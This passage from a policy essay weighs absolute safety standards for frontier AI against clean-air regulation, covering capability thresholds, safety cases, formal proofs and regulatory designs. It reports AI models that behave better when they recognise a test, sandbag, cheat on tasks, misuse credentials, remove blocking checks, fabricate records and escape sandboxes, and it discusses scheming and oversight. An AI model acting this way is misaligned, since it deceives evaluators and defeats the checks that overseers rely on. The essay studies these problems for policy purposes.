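These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not how often it considers the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

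A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 compared how often six of its models respected warnings in a test of that behaviour and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones. Yet the models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

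The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Under a standard that allowed cheating in at most 10% of cases, Fable 5.2 would have passed with that line and failed without it. The work took a couple of days and tested one change to one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

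Anthropic has tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering the model's internal activity. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in a discussion in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that weakening one internal signal of this awareness moderately increased misbehaviour. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested is a smaller problem than it sounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentions of being tested in a model's output have little effect on its behavior. But a regulator could not simply correct for test awareness, because its measured effects differ in size and even direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside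 evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Test suites also become less reliable as newer models recognise them as tests. Three leading models rated sessions from a range of common benchmarks as very likely to be tests, with an average score above 0.83 out of 1. OpenAI says that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can seem artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from a simulated tool can reveal a test. It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and with auditing agents that search for failures (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such a search can prove that a fault exists, but if it finds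 nothing, the failure rate remains unknown, because the auditor's attempts are not a random sample of real use.

### Capability thresholds

Most companies use capability thresholds, like the levels in Anthropic's scaling policy, rather than probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the practice to commitments that 16 developers signed at the Seoul summit in 2024.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a recent example. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, which required extra safeguards, but not with novel ones. It also checked whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research and found no sustained doubling.

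Such a threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster because testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. But the threshold measures ability rather than harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who wants to attack and what else they would need. If laboratory equipment became cheaper, for example, a model could become more dangerous without crossing any threshold, because its abilities would not have changed.

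Some thresholds also depend on what competitors have released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies' models offer the same dangerous help, each company could say that its model's help is not unique. An air standard, by contrast, applies to the combined pollution from every source.

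The decision is hardest when a model is near the threshold. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of its research, but nobody can measure this exactly. A company whose true speed-up was 2.2 times might estimate it in good faith at 1.8. The developer makes the decision itself, and is worse off if it finds that the model has crossed the threshold. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes since the previous report to its thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons. These may have been improvements, but EPA could not have changed a pollution limit without a public rulemaking.

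Testing a model against a capability threshold also gives better evidence that it is dangerous than that it is not. A model that designs a working weapon has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been prompted poorly or may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Safety cases and their reviewers

Nuclear and aviation regulators have long used safety cases. In a safety case, the developer states what it must show, argues from evidence that it has shown it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) favour a similar division of labour for AI because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for a young technology. Critics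 say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

Google DeepMind published a safety case to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. The company argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and it used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

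Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clarity but found several gaps:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
- It was unclear whether the tests covered the model alone or also the tools and memory that employees might give it.
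- DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with no covert behaviour by anyone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is stronger, since Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. Both examples show that ordinary oversight can miss a single harmful change, though DeepMind could reply that its argument concerned deliberate scheming, not accidents.

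The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour are not enough to justify such a high-stakes decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds DeepMind's argument into a larger safety case and reports that the larger case is also not mature enough to yield a level of confidence.

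Anthropic's *Risk Report* also sets out its argument claim by claim, but it expresses confidence in words. It calls hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having aims its developer did not intend) "very unlikely". This conclusion rests on four claims held with less confidence, in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from weaker claims is reasonable if the claims are independent, but less so if one blind spot affects them all. The report lists one possible blind spot, evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested), among its limitations. Anthropic has since described the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. No one could say whether a risk described as "low" would satisfy a cap of one in ten million.

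A safety case is a way of arguing that a system meets a standard, so somebody else still has to set the required level of safety. DeepMind says society should decide what counts as severe harm. If a legislature left "safe enough" undefined, the reviewer would in effect choose the level in each case and could take cost into account without saying so.

The review also depends on how much access the reviewers have. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.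 Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. EPA had more power over the carmakers in 1972 than these assessors have over OpenAI, because it could subpoena the carmakers' test results.

Reviews may also be too slow to keep up with new models. The review of DeepMind's case took three months and covered only one round of criticism. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks later. At that pace, a newer model might replace the one under review before the review is finished.

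| Form of standard | What someone measures | Who measures it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on probability | The estimated chance of a catastrophe each year | Risk analysts | Catastrophes are too rare to count, and safeguards can fail together |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do in tests, and how well its safeguards hold | Mainly the developer, with some outside testers | Ability is only a proxy for harm, a model may hide it, and the developer can move the line |
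| Safety case | The strength of an argument and its evidence | An independent reviewer | Somebody must first define "safe enough", and test results may not carry over to real use |

### Proposals for mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want proofs instead of test results. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The proof may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

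A proof would avoid the problem of counting trials because it covers every situation the world model describes. It would also hold whether or not the AI knew it was being tested. Engineers have already proved properties of real software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with roughly 9,000 lines of code that took about 20 person-years to verify.

A frontier model is much harder to verify because engineers did not write its billions of numerical parameters to follow rules that a proof could use. The proposal's supporters answer that a smaller program could check each action the model proposes and block any that lacks a proof of safety, so nobody would have to verify the whole model. AI systems could also reduce the labour by writing proofs.

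Andrew Dickson raised a deeper objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody can describe the physical world completely enough to get strong guarantees about it. A proof that an AI is safe applies to the real world only if this description, the world model, is right. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something important. The overall guarantee is then only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%, and a stricter proof would not lower that limit.

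Writing the specification may be just as difficult. To prove that a chatbot would never help anyone make a dangerous virus, someone would need a mathematical definition of help that excluded an ordinary biology lesson. The approach looks more promising for narrow jobs with well-understood physics, such as balancing an electricity grid. It could give good guarantees there long before it could for a general-purpose assistant.

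### How near the technology is

A standard could require a modest improvement or an invention that does not yet exist, depending on which property it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still described AI as lacking a "rigorous science" of evaluation, but engineers have made measurable progress on some properties.

Filters against dangerous requests are probably the closest to existing technology. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around its safeguards, for Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor's, and that Anthropic says they are just as robust. If so, the filters are becoming less of a burden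 on legitimate users. But these are Anthropic's own findings, and a determined attacker might still find a jailbreak that its testers missed.

Developers are also quickly getting better at keeping agents within their permitted limits. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most of the tasks required the model to break out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, but that 3.1% is still more than fifty tasks in which Mythos 5.2 broke the rules. Even a perfect score on 1,800 independent trials would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 600.

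Some of the improvement may also come from models getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often suspected that they were being tested than its other recent models did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored highly for awareness in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

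Showing that a model is too weak to cause a disaster becomes harder as models improve. DeepMind's case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers are trying to add some of them, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

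No known method can show that a capable model has no hidden aims and would behave the same way when it was sure nobody was watching. Monitoring and tools for examining a model's internal activity can detect some hidden aims and changes in behavior, but neither can yet rule out others. In 1972 only one of 500 test vehicles met the final emission limits for cars, but the EPA could identify that vehicle because it could measure the exhaust. An AI company might already have built a model with no hidden aims, but it would have no way to prove that.

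## Whether an absolute standard would force progress in AI safety

Frontier AI, like the car industry in 1970, has few manufacturers. But it has no equivalent of the companies that made catalysts, and nobody can yet measure its most serious risks.

### Frontier AI compared with the car industry

Five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A regulator could deal with each firm directly, and the firms can afford a great deal of safety research. The law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that how they divide their budgets matters more than how large those budgets are. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), he writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave it 1% to 2%. A rule that changed such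 decisions could redirect large resources quickly. But firms in a small industry can also hold back together more easily, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing.

AI developers have better commercial reasons to comply than the carmakers had, for some kinds of safety. Arbel's example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let competitors copy it and built a reputation on safety. Ford had offered belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 without gaining a competitive advantage. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, but a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon mostly protects other people, as a catalytic converter does, so customers have little reason to pay for it.

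Investors may still tolerate caution. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence, because the company had been publicly traded for only eleven days and other news may have moved the price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

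The role that outside suppliers played for carmakers is harder to fill in AI. A catalyst maker could sell much the same device to every carmaker, but much AI safety work changes how a developer trains its model, which outsiders cannot do without access to the model. Even independent checks lack a healthy market, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The regulator would therefore have to learn what is possible from the developers themselves. Arbel also notes that a developer that publishes a new safety technique bears the whole cost while its rivals use it for free. In Puller's model of competing firms, leakage of this kind stopped the research altogether.

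Foreign carmakers had to meet the same limits as American ones to sell cars in America. Congress could likewise apply an AI rule to every model sold in the country, but it could not stop a foreign developer from serving other markets or its own country's army. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The American government has already blocked individual AI models, although governments are supposed to be reluctant to halt a strategic industry. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI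 and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In mid-July the administration still controlled which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

These interventions make the threat to block a release more credible, but they do not show that a government would enforce a published standard. ARI complains that the administration blocks releases based on "unspecified criteria", and developers cannot do research to meet criteria they do not know.

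### When a developer would invest and when it would lobby

Under the investment condition derived earlier, a firm does safety research only if the expected loss from failing to comply, qL, exceeds c + R/p, where c is the cost of complying, R is the cost of the research and p is the research's chance of success.

Suppose research into a safeguard costs $2 billion and applying it costs another $1 billion. Blocking a release might cost the developer $20 billion if the block lasts a few months, or $500 billion if it lasts indefinitely. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on p.

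| Research problem | Chance of success | Expected loss needed | Credibility needed, $20 billion block | Credibility needed, $500 billion block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters for dangerous requests | 80% | $3.5 billion | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| Showing that a model has no hidden aims | 5% | $41 billion | Cannot be reached | 8.2% |

A fairly credible threat of a short block would make the developer improve its filters. No threat of a short block would make it work on hidden aims, because even if the block were certain, the developer would lose only $20 billion, less than the $41 billion needed to justify the work. The threat of an indefinite block could make it do both, if it thought the government was at least 8.2% likely to impose one. Much of the disagreement over absolute standards is about whether any government would indefinitely block one of its most valuable companies.

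Lobbying is worthwhile if it lowers that probability cheaply. If a block would cost a developer $20 billion and the developer does no research, cutting the chance of a block by five percentage points is worth $1 billion to it. A developer that works on filters needs relief only if the research fails, so the same cut is worth $200 million to it. We should therefore expect developers to lobby against every requirement, and most heavily against those they think they cannot meet.

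An unpredictable government also weakens the incentive. If officials may block a model that complies, with probability s, the condition becomes (q − s)L > c + R/p. Suppose they block half of the models that fail the standard and 40% of those that meet it. Complying then reduces the expected loss from a $20 billion block by only $2 billion, which is less than the filters alone cost. Frequent blocking therefore gives developers little reason to make models safer if the government blocks complying models almost as often as the rest.

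### The argument for an absolute standard

The case for excluding cost starts from the kind of harm AI could do. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California, say that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms" and that experts disagree about how likely these are. They nevertheless recommend balancing benefits against risks. An advocate of an absolute standard would answer that nobody can calculate that balance, because multiplying an enormous harm by a probability that might be one in a hundred or one in a million can justify almost any decision.

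The regulated companies would also supply most of the figures. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise. A regulator who had to prove that a safeguard was affordable would depend on their estimates, and the vinyl chloride makers' forecast shows how far wrong such estimates can be. Under a test like the one in the FRONTIER Act, developers would also strongly influence the estimate of benefits, because they would describe the benefits of their own products. The level of a standard based only on safety would not depend on either estimate.

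Finally, a ban on release gives the developer a reason to solve the problem itself. The developer loses sales every week it lacks adequate evidence of safety, and its competitors gain if they produce the evidence first. The ban also protects a cautious company from a less cautious one. Amodei calls six weeks a "substantial" delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the same condition bound them all, each would lose less ground by being cautious.

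Amodei supports roughly this kind of rule. According to WPXI, he wants the government to stop a company from training or releasing a model that passes a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. As the head of a leading developer, he may also expect Anthropic to meet such a rule more easily than its rivals. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act go further and propose a permanent ban that no safety improvement would lift.

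### The argument against one

*Regulating AI Development* (2026), by the physicist Steven Koonin, makes the fullest case against regulating how companies develop frontier models. Koonin thinks a safety test before release would probably be ineffective because the risks are so broad, people use models in so many ways, and the technology changes so quickly. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that a precautionary approach offers little guidance on what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Without an agreed measure of safety, officials enforcing an absolute standard would have to invent one for each model, and developers would not know what research to do.

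Koonin also argues that a lab could escape strict rules by moving abroad, spreading its work across several countries or publishing its models. Training a dangerous model looks much like any other heavy use of computers, so inspectors would have nothing as distinctive to look for as a nuclear enrichment plant. This is a strong objection to a worldwide limit but a weaker one to a national condition on release, because the frontier developers are few and well known, and they want American customers. His remark that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build capable AI is hard to reconcile with the cost of frontier systems, though a small group could adapt a powerful model that someone else had published.

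The most difficult objection may be that an absolute standard would delay AI's benefits. Koonin lists faster drug discovery, better diagnosis and improved weather forecasts. The losses from strict clean air laws were mostly money and jobs. If AI shortens the search for a cancer treatment, people could die because a model was delayed, and a rule that leaves out benefits would not count those deaths. Judge Williams noticed the same problem on a small scale with cosmetic dyes. Supporters can reply that existing models remain available during a delay, so people lose only the extra benefit of the next one, but this reply gets weaker as the delay gets longer.

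Koonin thinks the people who benefit from AI are too numerous and vocal for any government to restrain its development indefinitely. If he is right, Congress would suspend an absolute standard the first time it blocked something popular, as it suspended the saccharin ban. The export controls of June 2026 are a partial example. Combs's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) describes swift opposition, and the government lifted the controls the next day. But officials had imposed them without a published safety standard, so their quick removal is weak evidence of how long a statute would last.

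Few of these critics favour doing nothing. Koonin would make developers keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, test results and incidents and share them confidentially with a government body. Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise and flexible legal powers now, so that they can act quickly if the danger becomes clearer. They warn that waiting for certainty first may leave too little time.

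### Harm that cannot be undone

Although Los Angeles has missed its ozone deadlines for half a century, its air is much cleaner than it was in 1970. Every cut in pollution helps somebody, even if the region never reaches the limit. But if an AI system killed a large part of humanity or permanently escaped control, later improvements would not help the victims.

Partial progress on AI safety would still be valuable, because halving the probability of a catastrophe halves the expected loss. But regulators could not rely on missing a target, measuring the gap and writing another plan, which is how they cleaned the air. Extensions would also be much more dangerous. If releasing inadequately protected models carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, postponing the standard for five years, as happened with the hydrocarbon limit, would mean a cumulative risk of almost 5%.

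Irreversible harm also changes Judge Leventhal's comparison of the two mistakes a regulator can make. He could treat wrongly granting a suspension as the lesser mistake because a year of slightly dirtier cars would do only modest harm. When one release might do permanent harm, wrongly granting a suspension is likely to be the worse mistake. Fining the company afterward is also useless, since the company and the court might no longer exist.

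The wildlife law is a closer precedent for AI than the air law, because extinction is also permanent and Congress chose to prohibit it. Yet officials routinely negotiated under the law, and Congress added an exemption soon after the prohibition stopped a nearly finished dam. Permanent harm is a reason for a strict rule, but politicians may still not keep one.

The argument also applies to only some AI risks. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was serious, but the company survived it. Society can recover from most incidents that cause a billion dollars of damage, though they are terrible for the people affected. Regulators can learn from failures of this kind, and an ordinary feasibility or cost-benefit standard may work better for them than an absolute one.

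Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is a reason to be cautious about delay as well. If losing that race would also be permanent, delay carries an irreversible risk too. The choice then depends on which danger is more likely and how much a given rule would change each, not on irreversibility alone.

### Five designs

A legislature could use the threat of a block in several ways, or try to encourage safety research without one.

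| Design | Reason for the developer to do research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on release | It can sell the model sooner | Nobody may know how to satisfy the condition |
| Dated target | It avoids the sanction when the date arrives | Unsafe models remain legal until then |
| Technology-based floor, then a review of remaining risk | A leader can raise its rivals' costs | The floor may be too low and the review late |
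| Limit on the pace of development | None, unless evidence of safety shortens the wait | Time may pass without progress |
| Subsidy | The research costs it less | It need not use what it discovers |

Unlike the car standards, a condition on release can be enforced without closing the company, let alone the industry, because a developer can keep selling its older AI models while a new one is blocked. The condition has to cover use inside the company, because a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous model for its own research. Both Amodei and ARI want rules to cover internal use.

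A dated target suits a defined engineering task, such as protecting a model's files against theft by a capable spy agency, better than it suits a fast-changing technology. A target based on a property of models could be obsolete before its date arrived. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it had more computing power to work through each question. Until then, rule-writers had treated the amount of computing used in training as a rough sign of danger. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's vetoed bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They suggest regulating companies according to their spending on AI research instead, and looking at everything a company does.

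The blueprint from ARI resembles the 1990 law on toxic air pollutants. The government would set minimum standards using the best current practice, outside research and its own tests, then raise them in regular cycles. Proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", and the required safety margin could never fall. If a developer demonstrated a better safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone. Puller's results suggest that this would encourage invention among close competitors and discourage it if one company dominated. The later increases would have to come much faster than EPA's second stage, because the 1990 law scheduled the review of remaining risk for eight years after the first limits, and ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine.

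Limits on pace are easier to check. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The testing group METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A limit would give safety researchers time to catch up. However, a fixed wait lasts just as long whether or not the developer uses the time well, so in the investment model it gives no reason to do research. Anthropic's six-week delay is better in this respect, because Amodei says he will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

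Arbel favours subsidies, partly because he sees little political support for mandates. His precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave rich drug companies a tax credit for working on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of approved treatments. He also proposes a tax credit for customers who choose certified systems, which would give developers a reason to adopt safeguards as well as invent them. He admits safety research is hard to distinguish from research that only makes models more capable. Koonin, who opposes strict rules, also wants public money for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If that research succeeded, it could provide the measure that an absolute standard lacks.

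These designs can be combined. A regulator could set a condition on release for the few irreversible dangers, where the strictest rule is most justified, and a rising minimum standard for everything else. Subsidies would help most with research that is unlikely to succeed, such as detecting a model's hidden aims, because the threat of a short block on release gives a developer no reason to attempt it.

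### How a weak rule could backfire

Regulators must also decide which companies a standard binds. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The two agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist chooses how much to add.

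In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the product's final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38, a level it already exceeds. This rule makes the product less safe, because the developer can now do no safety work and rely on the specialist to reach 0.38 alone. The developer's share of revenue falls by 0.06, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises slightly.

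| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the last row, regulating both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the rule provides that assurance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that backfires, as long as both companies receive a share of the revenue, but that a floor on the specialist at or above the unregulated level cannot. They found both the harmful and the beneficial effects again in 49,686 simulated games where the companies also invested in performance.

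The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator enforces the floor perfectly and that the specialist can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. It includes no rival developers and no uncertainty about whether safety work succeeds. Several of these assumptions fit catastrophic risk badly. A specialist such as a medical software company probably could not remove hidden aims from an AI model it had bought. If customers paid nothing for a kind of safety, the developer in the simple version would not provide any, so a weak rule could not lead it to provide less.

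The result is therefore a reason for caution about rules that bind only the companies that adapt AI, not evidence against absolute standards. It matters for Koonin's position because he considers rules on the use of AI much more workable than rules on its development.

### The exits a workable rule would need

Congress is more likely to abolish a standard under pressure if it allows no exemptions. But exemptions can also leave a standard with little effect, as the national security exemption for Gulf oil shows, so the conditions for granting them matter as much as the level of safety the standard requires.

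A developer would need permission to run a blocked model for safety research, since otherwise the developer could never produce the evidence required for release. The permission should require strict isolation, because the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. A limited release to vetted users could also make sense for some dangers. In June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies before lifting the remaining controls. Limited release works when the danger is misuse by customers, but it gives much less protection if the danger is the model itself.

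For harms that society can recover from, the one-year suspension in the 1970 car law is a good pattern, because firms had to show good faith and meet an interim limit to get it. For irreversible harms, developers should not be allowed to release a model merely because no safeguard is available, since that would waive the requirement exactly when nobody knew how to make the model safe.

Developers will also ask for an exemption when a competitor is close behind, like the one Anthropic included in its own policy. If leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, such an exemption would almost always apply. A narrower version could apply only when a foreign rival had already released an equally dangerous model and officials found that a domestic release would reduce the total danger, for example by helping defenders.

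Some national security exemption is probably unavoidable. It should cover one model and one government use at a time, expire unless officials renew it, and never authorise commercial release. The Gulf exemption had none of these limits.

Emergency blocks also need time limits, or developers would fear arbitrary use. Under ARI's plan, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The second provision is risky when harms are irreversible, because a court's delay could let a developer release a dangerous model. Requiring the court to rule by the deadline would protect the developer without that risk.

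The standard also has to change as the science does. The Delaney Clause kept banning additives after scientists had learned to tell trivial risks from serious ones. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement when a better method gave the same protection, but not accept a smaller margin of safety. ARI's nine-year expiry is harder to defend because, while it would force Congress to reconsider an old rule, it would also let opponents end the rule by preventing a vote.
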